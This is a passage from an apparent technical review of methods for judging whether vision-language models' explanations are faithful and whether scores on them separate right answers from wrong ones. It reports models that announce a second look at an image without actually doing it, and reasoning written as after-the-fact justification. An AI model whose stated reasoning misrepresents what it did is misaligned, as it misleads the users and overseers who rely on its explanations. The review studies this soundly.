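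The models mostly failed to detect the swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which answers 84% to 89% of the questions correctly when given either image from the start, answered 34.1% correctly after the swap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Accuracy fell by 48 percentage points for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 18 for the ordinary version. Accuracy also fell steadily as the team kept more of the earlier reasoning. Even when the new image was unrelated to the old one, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the change in only 35.6% of cases.

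The same model's accuracy recovered to 85.4% when Shi and colleagues closed its response and had the user ask it to check the image again, with the image and earlier reasoning unchanged. The model could therefore read the new image, but saying that it would check did not make it do so. Consistent with this, internal measurements showed that the user's request raised the model's attention to the image far more than its own statement did. Artificially doubling attention to the image raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from 36.6% to 54.8%.

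Readers should give no credit to a sentence in a trace that announces a second look at the image. In real use, nobody swaps the image halfway through, so a check in name only does no harm if the first reading was right. But readers want a check because the first reading may have been wrong. An app could send a separate request to look again, and these results suggest that the model would then actually look. They don't show that it would catch its own mistakes, because the second image in these tests was different. When the image is the same, a model may well misread it the same way twice, as Jin and colleagues found with medical questions.

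Shi and colleagues also could not run the swap test on closed models, because it requires writing inside the model's response, which companies' programming interfaces don't allow. EDCT and the simpler tests that remove or replace the image only require sending the model a picture and a question.

Some newer models zoom in on parts of an image as they reason, and the crops look like evidence a person could inspect. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops with ones from the wrong place. The average accuracy of two such models changed by less than 2 percentage points on each benchmark, while planting errors in the written reasoning lowered it by 3 to 13 points. The models may have got the detail from the original image, which was still available, but their answers did not depend on the crops they displayed.

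### Auditing a model or checking one answer

An EDCT test with two edits takes about a dozen calls to language and vision-language models, plus generating two images and running the programs that check them. Visual Fidelity needs one call to write its questions and usually about two more to answer them. An organisation choosing a model for thousands of blind users can afford a few hundred EDCT tests, and over that many tests, errors in individual edits and verdicts partly average out. The results can also show which kinds of evidence a model handles badly, such as spatial relations. In their 2025 paper, Ding and colleagues also recommend keeping the prompts, edited images and judge's reasons as records for auditors, with the European Union's AI Act in mind.

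The test is much less suited to judging a single answer. With two edits, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and two people disagree about roughly one edit in eight. The user would also have to wait for the image edits. More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure whether the answer is right. The model that said "rugby" scored 0, but its answer to the original photograph was presumably correct, so rejecting it because of the score would have been a mistake.

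If an answer is important enough to check, asking the question again without the image is quick. When the model gives the same answer from the wording alone, the answer depends less on the visual details in the explanation than it seems to, though it may still be right.

A reader who only wants a right answer doesn't strictly need a faithful explanation. He and colleagues test their scores against correctness and people's decisions, so a score can pass even if none of the explanations reflect what drove the answers. A model that misreads a photograph is likely to describe it wrongly and also answer wrongly, so a false description can signal a wrong answer without having caused it. Liu and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between how faithful a model's visual reasoning was and how accurate its answers were.

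Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to use the reason itself. Suppose a model says that a pan is safe to touch because the hob's indicator light is off. A blind user may reasonably conclude that the model will warn them when the light is on. If the model based its answer on how tidy the kitchen looked, it could be right today and still call the pan safe tomorrow when the light is on.

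## Measuring whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones

Anyone who wants to use a score to catch wrong answers can test it directly on a sample of questions with known answers, whether or not the explanations are faithful. The model answers and explains each question, a program scores the explanation, and a marker checks the answer against the known one. The score is useful if explanations of right answers tend to score higher than explanations of wrong ones.

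Five examples from He and colleagues form a very short list of this kind. The last two columns show two ways of combining Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness into one number.

| Answer | Correct? | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Yes | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Pink | Yes | 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.537 |
| Noon | No | 0.50 | 0.570 | 0.285 | 0.535 |
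| Spices | No | 0.50 | 0.555 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Empty | No | 0.50 | 0.393 | 0.197 | 0.447 |

### Discriminability and the area under the ROC curve

He and colleagues' main measure is discriminability, the gap between two averages:

Disc(S) = (mean of S over right answers) − (mean of S over wrong answers)

For the product in the table, right answers average 0.53 and wrong ones 0.25, so the discriminability is 0.28. For the average, the discriminability is slightly lower, at 0.26. A value of 0 means right and wrong answers score the same on average, and a negative value means wrong answers score higher.

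Medical statisticians call the same quantity the discrimination slope, which *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* credits to Yates. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* uses it to compare the predicted risk of patients who return to hospital with that of patients who do not.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures separation differently. The curve shows what happens as a cut-off moves from strict to lenient, by plotting the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The area under it has a simple meaning, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, express as a probability. In terms of a quality score,

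AUROC = P(a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong answer)

One measure takes every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong one and gives the share in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. Medical researchers call this the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

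The table has two right answers and three wrong ones, which makes six right-wrong pairs. With the product, "icing" scores higher than all three wrong answers and "pink" scores lower than all three, so the area is 3/6, or 0.5. With the average, both right answers score higher than all three wrong ones, though "pink" is only slightly above "noon", so the area is 1.

Which combination is better therefore depends on the measure. Discriminability depends on the size of the scores, so the 0.996 for "icing" can make up for the 0.073 for "pink", whereas the ROC area depends only on the order of the scores. Five examples that He and colleagues chose as illustrations cannot show which combination works better in general, but they show that a score can have respectable discriminability and still rank answers no better than chance. He and colleagues report discriminability but not the ROC area, which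 matters most when they compare ways to combine scores.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) treats the score as a probability of being right. If 100 answers each score 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

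ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | mean score in bin b − share right in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses 15 bins of equal width. The formula works for any number that comes with an answer, such as a model's stated confidence.

A low ECE does not mean that a score separates anything. Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 questions right.

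- If every answer scores 0.7, there is one occupied bin, its average score is 0.7 and its share of right answers is 0.7. The ECE is 0, a perfect result, but discriminability is also 0 and the ROC area is 0.5.
- If every right answer scores 0.4 and every wrong one 0.1, the ROC area is 1 and a cut-off of 0.25 would catch every mistake. But the ECE is 0.7 × |0.4 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.1 − 0| = 0.45, which is very poor.

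The second score is much more useful, and its high ECE is easy to fix. Anyone with a labelled sample can see that answers scored 0.4 are always right and answers scored 0.1 are always wrong, and can replace those scores with 1 and 0. No such replacement can make the first score separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives both the same number.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models' confidence and criticise earlier work for measuring only separation. Other papers now report both separation and calibration. For example, *FUSE* (2026), which estimates how uncertain a VLM's answers are, reports the ROC area and the ECE.

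This problem appears in He and colleagues' data. On A-OKVQA, informativeness had an ECE of 0.152 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanations, hardly worse than Visual Fidelity (0.137) or Contrastiveness (0.136). But nearly every explanation scored 1 on informativeness, and its discriminability was 0.000. A score that is always 1 has an ECE equal to the share of wrong answers, and the model was right 84.8% of the time, which gives 1 − 0.848 = 0.152.

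This suggests comparing any ECE with the one a constant score of 1 would have achieved. Visual Fidelity clearly beats that baseline for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with 0.197 against 0.304 on A-OKVQA and 0.271 against 0.443 on VizWiz. But when a model is usually right, a score that is high for nearly every answer looks well calibrated, and Visual Fidelity does not beat the baseline for GPT-4o, with 0.099 against 0.090 on A-OKVQA and 0.160 for both on VizWiz.

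### How the scores compare

This table gives each score's discriminability on the 500 questions that He and colleagues drew from each dataset, averaged over the three models.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
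| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Average of the two | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.283 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.149 |

Informativeness and commonsense plausibility barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness separates them best overall, but mainly because of A-OKVQA, where the questions come with real answer options. On VizWiz, the only dataset with questions from blind people, Visual Fidelity alone does better than any combination. Contrastiveness adds nothing there on average, and GPT-4o had to make up the alternative answers used to compute it.

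The team's claim that the new scores "almost always" do better than the old ones is too strong for simulatability. Simulatability separated right answers from wrong ones better than Visual Fidelity in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For that model, simulatability scored 0.247 against Visual Fidelity's 0.080 on A-OKVQA, 0.158 against 0.042 on VizWiz, and 0.195 against 0.038 on MMMU-Pro. It also beat the product on VizWiz and MMMU-Pro. Simulatability uses neither the image nor the other options, so these results count against the view that a score for VLM explanations has to use the image.

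The overall figures for simulatability (0.100) and Visual Fidelity (0.106) are nearly the same. He and colleagues ran a t-test on each gap, but this tests only whether the gap differs from zero, not whether one score separates right answers from wrong ones better than another. Some gaps are also based on few errors. For example, GPT-4o got 91% of the A-OKVQA questions right, which leaves only 45 wrong answers.

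The picture for ECE is different.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.270 | 0.364 | 0.407 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.237 | 0.348 | 0.487 | 0.357 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.275 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.501 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.174 | 0.337 | 0.251 | 0.254 |
| Average of the two | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.343 | 0.197 |
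| Product of the two | 0.184 | 0.337 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.173 | 0.325 | 0.201 | 0.233 |

The average has the lowest ECE overall, and Visual Fidelity has the worst ECE of all on MMMU-Pro, 0.501. Questions there need college-level knowledge, so a reasoning trace can describe every detail of a diagram correctly and still reach the wrong answer by applying the wrong formula. The models were also wrong very often. Informativeness had an ECE of 0.706 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.538 for GPT-4o, and if it was close to 1 throughout, as on A-OKVQA, the two models got only about 29% and 46% of the questions right. A score that stays high when most answers are wrong will have a large ECE, but Visual Fidelity still separated right answers from wrong ones on MMMU-Pro about as well as it did elsewhere.

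How high or low each score tends to be seems to explain much of this table. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than either of them, so the product tends to be low. Low scores suit MMMU-Pro, the hard dataset, where the product has the best ECE of any score. On VizWiz, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o were right about 84% of the time, the product is too low and has an ECE of 0.337. The average is higher, so it does well on the two easier datasets and badly on MMMU-Pro.

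So the ECE figures depend as much on how hard the questions were as on the scores, and an organisation with its own labelled sample could recalibrate the scores. ECE still matters when people see the raw score, since participants in He and colleagues' user studies made better decisions when shown scores with a lower ECE.

### Combining the two scores

Combining the scores can help because each detects problems that the other misses. Their product is high only when both scores are high. The same is true of their minimum, but it ignores the higher score, so 0.5 and 0.5 give the same result as 0.5 and 1. Averaging lets a high score make up for a low one.

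The discriminability figures may overstate the product's advantage over the average, because multiplying scores can widen the gap between right and wrong answers without separating them any better. Suppose explanations of right answers always score 0.9 on Visual Fidelity and 0.8 on Contrastiveness, and explanations of wrong answers always score 0.7 and 0.5. The products are 0.72 and 0.35, a gap of 0.37. The averages are 0.85 and 0.60, a gap of 0.25. Both combinations separate the answers perfectly, but the product has a much higher discriminability.

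Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, point out that a product and its square root always give the same ranking, yet taking the square root would reduce the product's gap from 0.37 to 0.26. The average's discriminability is always exactly halfway between those of its two parts, so it can never exceed that of the better part, however well the average ranks the answers.

Scale therefore probably explains some of the product's lead over the average (0.161 against 0.112), and ROC areas would show how much. The product beat both of its parts for all three models on A-OKVQA, but in only two of the six model-dataset combinations on the other datasets. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VizWiz, multiplying Visual Fidelity by Contrastiveness lowered the gap from 0.240 to 0.168.

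Usman and colleagues provide better evidence that multiplication can help. They wanted to pick the best of several attempts by a VLM at the same question, using two signals from inside the model: how concentrated its predictions were as it wrote each word, and what share of its attention went to the image. They ranked attempts by Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each signal and on the product of the two, then compared the accuracy of the top and bottom quarters. The difference was 3.5 percentage points for the first signal, 4.8 for the second and 6.0 for the product. This comparison uses only the order of the attempts, so the scale of the scores cannot have produced the gain.

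The gain came mostly from spotting attempts weak in both respects. These were right 43.4% of the time, compared with 47.9% or 48.3% for attempts strong in one respect and 49.5% for attempts strong in both. These signals are quite different from scores for explanations, and the differences in accuracy are small, but the results support the general idea that two weak signals can be worth combining when they fail on different answers.

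### The negative results for GPT-4o on VizWiz

For GPT-4o on VizWiz, most of the scores gave higher values to wrong answers than to right ones. Discriminability was −0.130 for simulatability, −0.113 for informativeness, −0.097 for Contrastiveness and −0.082 for the product. Only Visual Fidelity was positive, at 0.024, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

He and colleagues blame the reference answers, which come from crowd workers and are often narrow. One photograph shows a computer screen with Windows 7 being set up. GPT-4o said the screen read "set up windows", which was visible, but the reference answers were variants of "windows 7 home premium", so the answer counted as wrong. In another photograph, GPT-4o recognised downtown Toronto from a bank's logo on a tower, but the workers had written "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers". Both explanations had a Visual Fidelity of 1.

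To see how common this was, an expert reviewed 20 randomly chosen answers from each model that were marked wrong but had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9. Of the 20, 12 were valid for GPT-4o, 5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. He et al. conclude that the negative figures reflect a limitation of the reference answers, not a failure of the scores.

Automatic marking can label right answers as wrong. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), which compared automatic and human marking on four datasets including VizWiz, gives examples of answers that received no credit automatically but that all five human raters accepted. A single expert's verdicts also call for caution, because the five raters showed low agreement on 32% of the questions.

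Twelve out of 20 is also a rough estimate. The true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and the estimate covers only errors with a high Visual Fidelity. The share is probably lower among the other errors, because a valid answer usually comes with a true explanation. The expert also did not look for the opposite mistake, in which the reference answer is wrong and the marker accepts a bad answer. *VQA Therapy* (2023) suggests that this happens too. Of 20,930 VizWiz answers in that study that two or more workers had agreed on, 3,309 were rejected by at least one later worker, often because the photograph was too dark or blurred for the worker to be sure.

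Bad labels do not by themselves turn a positive result negative. Santilli and colleagues show that if marking errors have nothing to do with the score, they pull the ROC area towards 0.5. For a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the average shift from e random errors among N labels as

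shift ≈ (e / N) × |2A − 1|

where A is the true area. With 50 errors in 500 labels and a true area of 0.75, the measured area would be about 0.70. Discriminability shrinks in a similar way. If 60% of GPT-4o's rejected answers were valid and scored like its accepted ones, the measured gap would be 40% of the true gap, but still positive.

The gap can fall below zero only if the valid answers that the marker rejected score higher than the ones it accepted. With invented alternatives, which VizWiz also uses, GPT-4o's Contrastiveness had a gap of 0.111 on A-OKVQA. For a true gap of that size to be measured as −0.097, the rejected valid answers would have to score much higher than the accepted answers, by about 0.24, even if 60% of the rejected answers were valid.

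Santilli and colleagues found that marking and scoring can both depend on the length of an answer, which systematically distorts the result. Similarly, He and colleagues report that GPT-4o tends to give more detail than the reference answers. The extra detail makes a mismatch more likely, and it may also give the explanation more to support the answer with. Simulatability, which needs no invented alternatives, had the most negative result, which is consistent with the fault lying partly outside the new scores.

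The defence omits another possible cause. The prompt told models to reply "Unanswerable" when they lacked information, but He and colleagues kept only questions that most workers could answer. A cautious "Unanswerable" would then count as wrong, even if its explanation, such as that the photograph is too blurred to read, was true and supported the reply well.

The choice of verifier also mattered for Visual Fidelity. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while keeping the same answers and reference answers, raised discriminability from 0.024 to 0.104 and made it statistically significant. The labels cannot account for that difference, so part of the poor result with GPT-4o must come from the verifier.

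The defence therefore shows that the VizWiz figures for GPT-4o are unreliable, but not that the scores would have worked with better labels. Chance may also have played a part, since only one of the negative figures, the one for simulatability, was statistically significant. GPT-4o had only about 80 wrong answers on VizWiz, so several people could mark all of them, along with a sample of the accepted answers, without seeing the scores. If 60% turned out to be valid, about 32 real errors would remain, a small sample for judging any score.

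Label noise affects the results on A-OKVQA and MMMU-Pro less, because a multiple-choice answer either matches the right option or does not. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) found that noise in the labels can change which confidence measure ranks first, and therefore recommends testing these measures on multiple-choice questions. However, such questions are less like real use, since people who ask about a photo of a bottle don't supply four options.

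### Newer models

How well Visual Fidelity separates right answers from wrong ones depends on which model wrote the explanations. On every dataset, it worked best for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the weakest of the three models. On VizWiz, the gap was 0.240 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 0.042 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A weak model may invent details whenever it misreads a picture, while a stronger model's mistakes are harder to find by checking what it says it saw. If so, the score could be less useful for current models than these averages suggest, since the tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and LLaVA-v1.5-7B dates from 2023. But the figures were higher with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the verifier, so it's also possible that stronger models just need a stricter check.

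*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. The researchers collected 7,000 reasoning traces from seven small VLMs, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL, on visual puzzles, mathematics and college-level questions. GPT-4o labelled each trace for whether it mentioned the image's content and whether its claims about the image were accurate.

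The answer was right 87.8% of the time when the claims were accurate and 26.9% of the time otherwise. This gap was largest on the puzzles (71.7 percentage points) and smallest on MMMU (45.1), where answers depend more on knowledge. Just mentioning what was in the image did not make a right answer more likely, so the link depends on the description being accurate.

These percentages group cases by whether the description was accurate, while discriminability groups them by whether the answer was right. Regrouping the cases by answer shows that about 71% of right answers and 11% of wrong answers came with accurate claims, a discriminability of 0.60. Visual Fidelity's discriminability on MMMU-Pro was 0.099.

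A difference this large is suspicious. Nyandwi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer along with each trace, and they do not list the image among its inputs. A judge that has the correct answer can easily infer from a wrong one that the model misread something. The checks on the judge's reliability also used traces from text-only models, which contain no visual claims. The result supports the direction of the effect in newer models, but gives little evidence of its size for a verifier without the correct answer, such as one in an app for blind users.

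*RiskCueBench* (2026) found a similar association in video. Models were given footage of the early signs of a possible accident or other danger and predicted what would happen. Another model, from Google's Gemini family, rated how closely their reasoning matched the visible evidence. The share of correct predictions rose substantially with the rating.

Repeating He and colleagues' tests on the best current models would require far more questions. A model that is right 97% of the time makes about 15 mistakes in 500 questions, so the average score for wrong answers would be based on only 15 cases. Collecting 100 mistakes would require more than 3,000 questions or a deliberately harder set. The scores might behave differently on a harder set, as they did on MMMU-Pro.

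## Sound explanations with wrong answers, and unsound ones with right answers

Discriminability compares averages, so it doesn't show how often an individual score is high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. Sorting answers by whether they are right and whether their explanations are sound does show this. For now, a sound explanation means one that describes the image truthfully and supports its answer.

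| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound explanation** | The score is high and the reader accepts a right answer. Example: icing on the cupcakes. | The score is high and the reader accepts a wrong answer, a false acceptance. Example: the advertisement that a model called persuasive because it showed a coffee machine. |
| **Unsound explanation** | The score is low and the reader rejects a right answer, a false rejection. Example: a model calls a first-aid kit a gift box but still answers correctly. | The score is low and warns the reader off a wrong answer. Example: the photograph taken in the afternoon that a model placed at noon. |

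Someone who sees only the score knows roughly whether an explanation is sound, but not whether the answer is right. The score helps them judge the answer only if the share of right answers differs between sound and unsound explanations. If 90% of sound explanations and 50% of unsound ones come with right answers, the score is useful for this. If both shares are 75%, it doesn't help them judge the answer, however good the explanations are.

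### A count of all four cells

Lee and colleagues filled in this table for their four small VLMs, which predicted whether an image would persuade people of a message. Each model answered yes or no for about 200 test images, half of them persuasive, and the team repeated the experiment with five random data splits. A rationale counted as valid if GPT-6 Astra rated its claims as grounded in the image and GPT-5 rated the prediction as following from the rationale. With only two possible answers, an argument for one is largely an argument against the other, so a valid rationale would probably score well on both Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness.

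The team then trained the models on rationales that larger models had written after being given the right answer. These are the averages over the four models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rationale, right answer | 32.9% | 58.9% |
| Valid rationale, wrong answer | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Invalid rationale, right answer | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Invalid rationale, wrong answer | 21.8% | 5.9% |

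Training improved both the rationales and the answers, but the rationales became less useful for judging whether an answer was right. Before training, the models were right 60% of the time when the rationale was valid and 52% when it wasn't. After training, the figures were 75% and 72%. Discriminability fell from about 0.07 to 0.02, and only LLaVA-1.6-7B kept a clear gap. For Phi-3.5-Vision, wrong answers came with valid rationales slightly more often than right ones did.

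The explanations improved, but the remaining wrong answers also became harder to spot. Wrong answers fell from 44% of all answers to 26%, while the share of them with a valid rationale rose from half to 77%.

When their rationales were invalid, the models were 52% accurate before training, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced yes-or-no task. After training, they were 72% accurate in such cases, so they may have learned to reach the answer without relying on their stated reasons. Models trained on the answers alone were nearly as accurate as those trained with rationales (73.3% balanced accuracy, against 74.5%).

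Errors by the judge, GPT-6 Astra, could account for some of this. When it disagreed with a majority of human raters about whether a rationale was grounded, it had usually rejected one that they accepted. Some of the "invalid" rationales are therefore probably sound, which would make any difference between the rows look smaller. Moving them to the other row would add to the wrong answers with sound rationales, so the 19.9% may be too low.

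Persuasiveness is also partly a matter of opinion. The main test used only images on which at least 75% of the counted votes agreed, but Lee and colleagues also tested 246 images on which four people had split evenly. The two trained models produced grounded rationales about as often for the evenly split images as for those in the main test (87% against 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 77% against 78% for Gemma-3-4B). A high rationale score therefore doesn't show whether people agree on the answer.

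Another experiment tested whether training on better rationales improves a model's answers. The team used GPT-5 to correct flawed rationales in the training data, then retrained the models. Accuracy rose by less than a point for two models and fell by 1.3 and 1.6 points for the others. One correction suggests why better rationales didn't reliably help. An image of a despairing person in a cluttered room was unpersuasive for the message "Clean your home's windows", and the original rationale cited the mess and the mood. The corrected version added that the windows were filthy and that there were cleaning supplies, which described the image more fully but made a less decisive case for "unpersuasive". The amount of training text also differed between the two conditions, so the small changes in accuracy may have other causes.

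### How sound explanations come with wrong answers

A model can describe an image correctly and then draw a bad conclusion from it, as in the coffee machine example. To measure the same kind of reasoning, Lee and colleagues took images that a model had wrongly called persuasive and counted the rationales that relied on the mere presence of something related to the message. Before training, these made up 74% of the rationales for Phi-3.5-Vision, 20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and under 1% for Gemma-3-4B. Training cut Phi's figure to 30% but raised Gemma's to 10%. Because the rates vary so much, a warning designed around one model's errors may not suit another model.

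A verifier can't catch this kind of mistake, because the picture does contain a coffee machine. It also can't catch mistakes caused by missing knowledge, as on MMMU-Pro's college-level questions. A model might accurately describe the colour and border of a skin lesion but fail to identify the disease they indicate.

Uppaal and colleagues also found a surprisingly loose connection between sound explanations and right answers on questions that mainly test perception, which should be easier for a verifier. They compared how often their judge marked perception sentences in the reasoning traces as false with how often the final answers were correct. All four models have seven billion parameters and come from the same base model. The last two columns show the results after Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false sentences for the model to rewrite.

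| Model and question set | False perception sentences | Right answers | False, after rewriting | Right, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% | 2.3% | 47.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 37.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 82.8% |
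| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% | 7.9% | 64.3% |

On MMVP, the most accurate model wrote the most false perception sentences, and the least accurate model wrote the fewest. ThinkLite-VL made the fewest false statements on the question set where it did worst. An organisation that chose a model by the truthfulness of its traces could easily pick the one that gives the most wrong answers.

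These comparisons don't rule out that, within each model, answers that follow a misreading are wrong more often than the rest. Uppaal and colleagues give examples of true traces with wrong answers and false traces with right ones, but don't count such cases.

Their figures do allow a rough minimum for one cell. Human annotators found about 3.3 perception sentences per trace in 300 of ThinkLite-VL's traces from MMEvalPro. If its MMVP traces are similar, a rate of 8.4% means about 28 false sentences in every 100 traces, so at most 28 of those traces contain one. But 65 of every 100 answers were wrong, so at least 37 in 100 must have combined a wrong answer with a trace in which the judge found nothing false.

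That is a lot for a test of perception, and bad inference probably doesn't explain all of it. The judge presumably missed some misreadings, since it agreed only moderately with people on false sentences. Other traces may never have mentioned the detail that determined the answer.

The rewriting experiment shows that misreading the picture causes some of the errors. Accuracy rose in five of the six rows, by as much as nine points on HallusionBench. But removing false sentences was not always enough to raise accuracy. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the checking for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, it removed almost as many false sentences as Claude had, yet accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. Claude may have helped partly by steering the model towards Claude's own, better reading of the picture.

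### How unsound explanations come with right answers

A model that answers from clues in the question can be right regardless of what it writes about the image, and training can make it rely on those clues more. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained on medical questions without images, and one trained on medical questions with images. Both trained versions were produced by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, whether or not the model had used the image.

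The team asked each version 400 questions from four medical collections, once with the right image, once with a plain grey one and once with another image from the same collection. Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The gain in accuracy is only nine questions and could be chance, while the fall in changed answers is about 34 questions and is less likely to be.

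The clearest evidence comes from PMC-VQA, the dataset that also supplied the training questions for the version trained with images. On new PMC-VQA questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 29% to 48% with the grey one. Most of what the model learned seems to have been usable without the right image.

Across all four collections, 53% of the original model's right answers were still right when it saw the wrong image. After training with images, this share rose to 61%. For these answers, how well the explanation described the picture could have little effect on whether the answer was right.

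A model can use the image and still give the same answer after the image is swapped. If the question is whether the liver is normal, both scans may show a normal liver. The results from VQA-RAD, a collection of radiology questions, are also ambiguous. The version trained with images changed its answer after a swap on 29 of 100 questions, down from 43 for the original, but the swap lowered its accuracy by 17 points instead of 9. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as weaker dependence on the image. It's also possible that the original model often changed its answers erratically, while the trained one changed them mainly when the new image required a different answer.

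When a model gets its answer from the wording, the visual details it gives are a justification after the fact. Uppaal and colleagues describe how this can happen even when the reasoning comes before the answer. The model can reach an answer directly through learned associations while generating a reasoning trace that doesn't contribute to it.

In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, the version trained without images received a chest X-ray and the question "Is the liver normal?" Its response included the caveat that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but described the liver as appearing normal, with no obvious enlargement. The version trained with images declined to answer. However, it made specific visual claims in 70% of its responses overall. In 61% of those, its answer stayed the same after a swap, compared with 54.5% for the original model.

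Some false statements are irrelevant to the answer. Lee and colleagues also trained models with a reward for right answers only. Given a picture of a police officer holding a first-aid kit, one of these models called the kit a gift box. It still correctly judged the picture unpersuasive for "Prepare for national emergencies", because little else in the scene suggested an emergency. In the same set of results, 27 of the 31 rationales with ungrounded claims accompanied right predictions.

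The same training produced rationales that contradicted their own answers. One rationale gave reasons why a picture effectively warned people to keep flammable items away from a gas stove, but the model's answer, which was correct, was that the picture was unpersuasive. The predictions were right in 17 of 21 such contradictions, so a reader who trusted the rationale over the answer would usually have been wrong.

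### Where the link is strong, and what counts as sound

The link between an accurate explanation and a correct answer should be strongest when the explanation describes the answer itself. If a question asks for the number on a dial and the model misreads it, the explanation and the answer are both wrong. This fits the finding by Nyandwi and colleagues that the gap was larger on puzzles than on college-level questions. When the answer requires more knowledge or inference beyond the description, the model has more chances to make a mistake even if the description is true.

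When a model can answer a question without the image, a right answer is weaker evidence that its explanation is sound. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so many unsound explanations will accompany right answers. Clues in the wording make this more common, as in the medical collections. Matters of judgement are difficult because an honest observer can usually find true details that favour either answer.

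A blind person who asks what is in a bottle is in a fairly good position by these standards, because the answer is visible in the photograph, there are no options to guess from, and the question contains few clues. If the description is false, the person should therefore have good reason to doubt the answer. A description that looks true is less reassuring, because the verifier may have misread the label in the same way as the model.

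These conclusions combine studies that don't mean the same thing by a sound explanation.

| Study | What counts as sound |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A high share of the checkable details are true, and the explanation favours its answer over the others |
| Uppaal and colleagues | The sentences about the image are true |
| Lee and colleagues | The rationale as a whole is grounded in the image and supports the prediction |
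| Zafar and colleagues | The answer changes when the image does |

Only Zafar and colleagues' measure tests what the answer depends on, and it doesn't check whether any claim is true. It counts an accurate description of a healthy liver as "hallucinated" if the model would have given the same answer for another scan. The percentages from these studies therefore can't go into one table as estimates of the same four cells.

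Metrics with the same name can measure different things. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also reports "image sensitivity", but defines it as the share of answers that stay the same after a swap, so a low figure is good there but bad in *Beyond Accuracy*. The 2026 paper's "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" counts visual claims that persist when the image is removed, whether or not the answer changes.

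Whether an explanation counts as sound also depends on how strict the scoring is. Lee and colleagues' judge failed the whole rationale about the gift box. Visual Fidelity would presumably have counted the police officer and the people standing around as correct, and given the same rationale a score of about 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, that score would move the answer from the unsound row to the sound one.

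## The model's own confidence and agreement between models as alternatives

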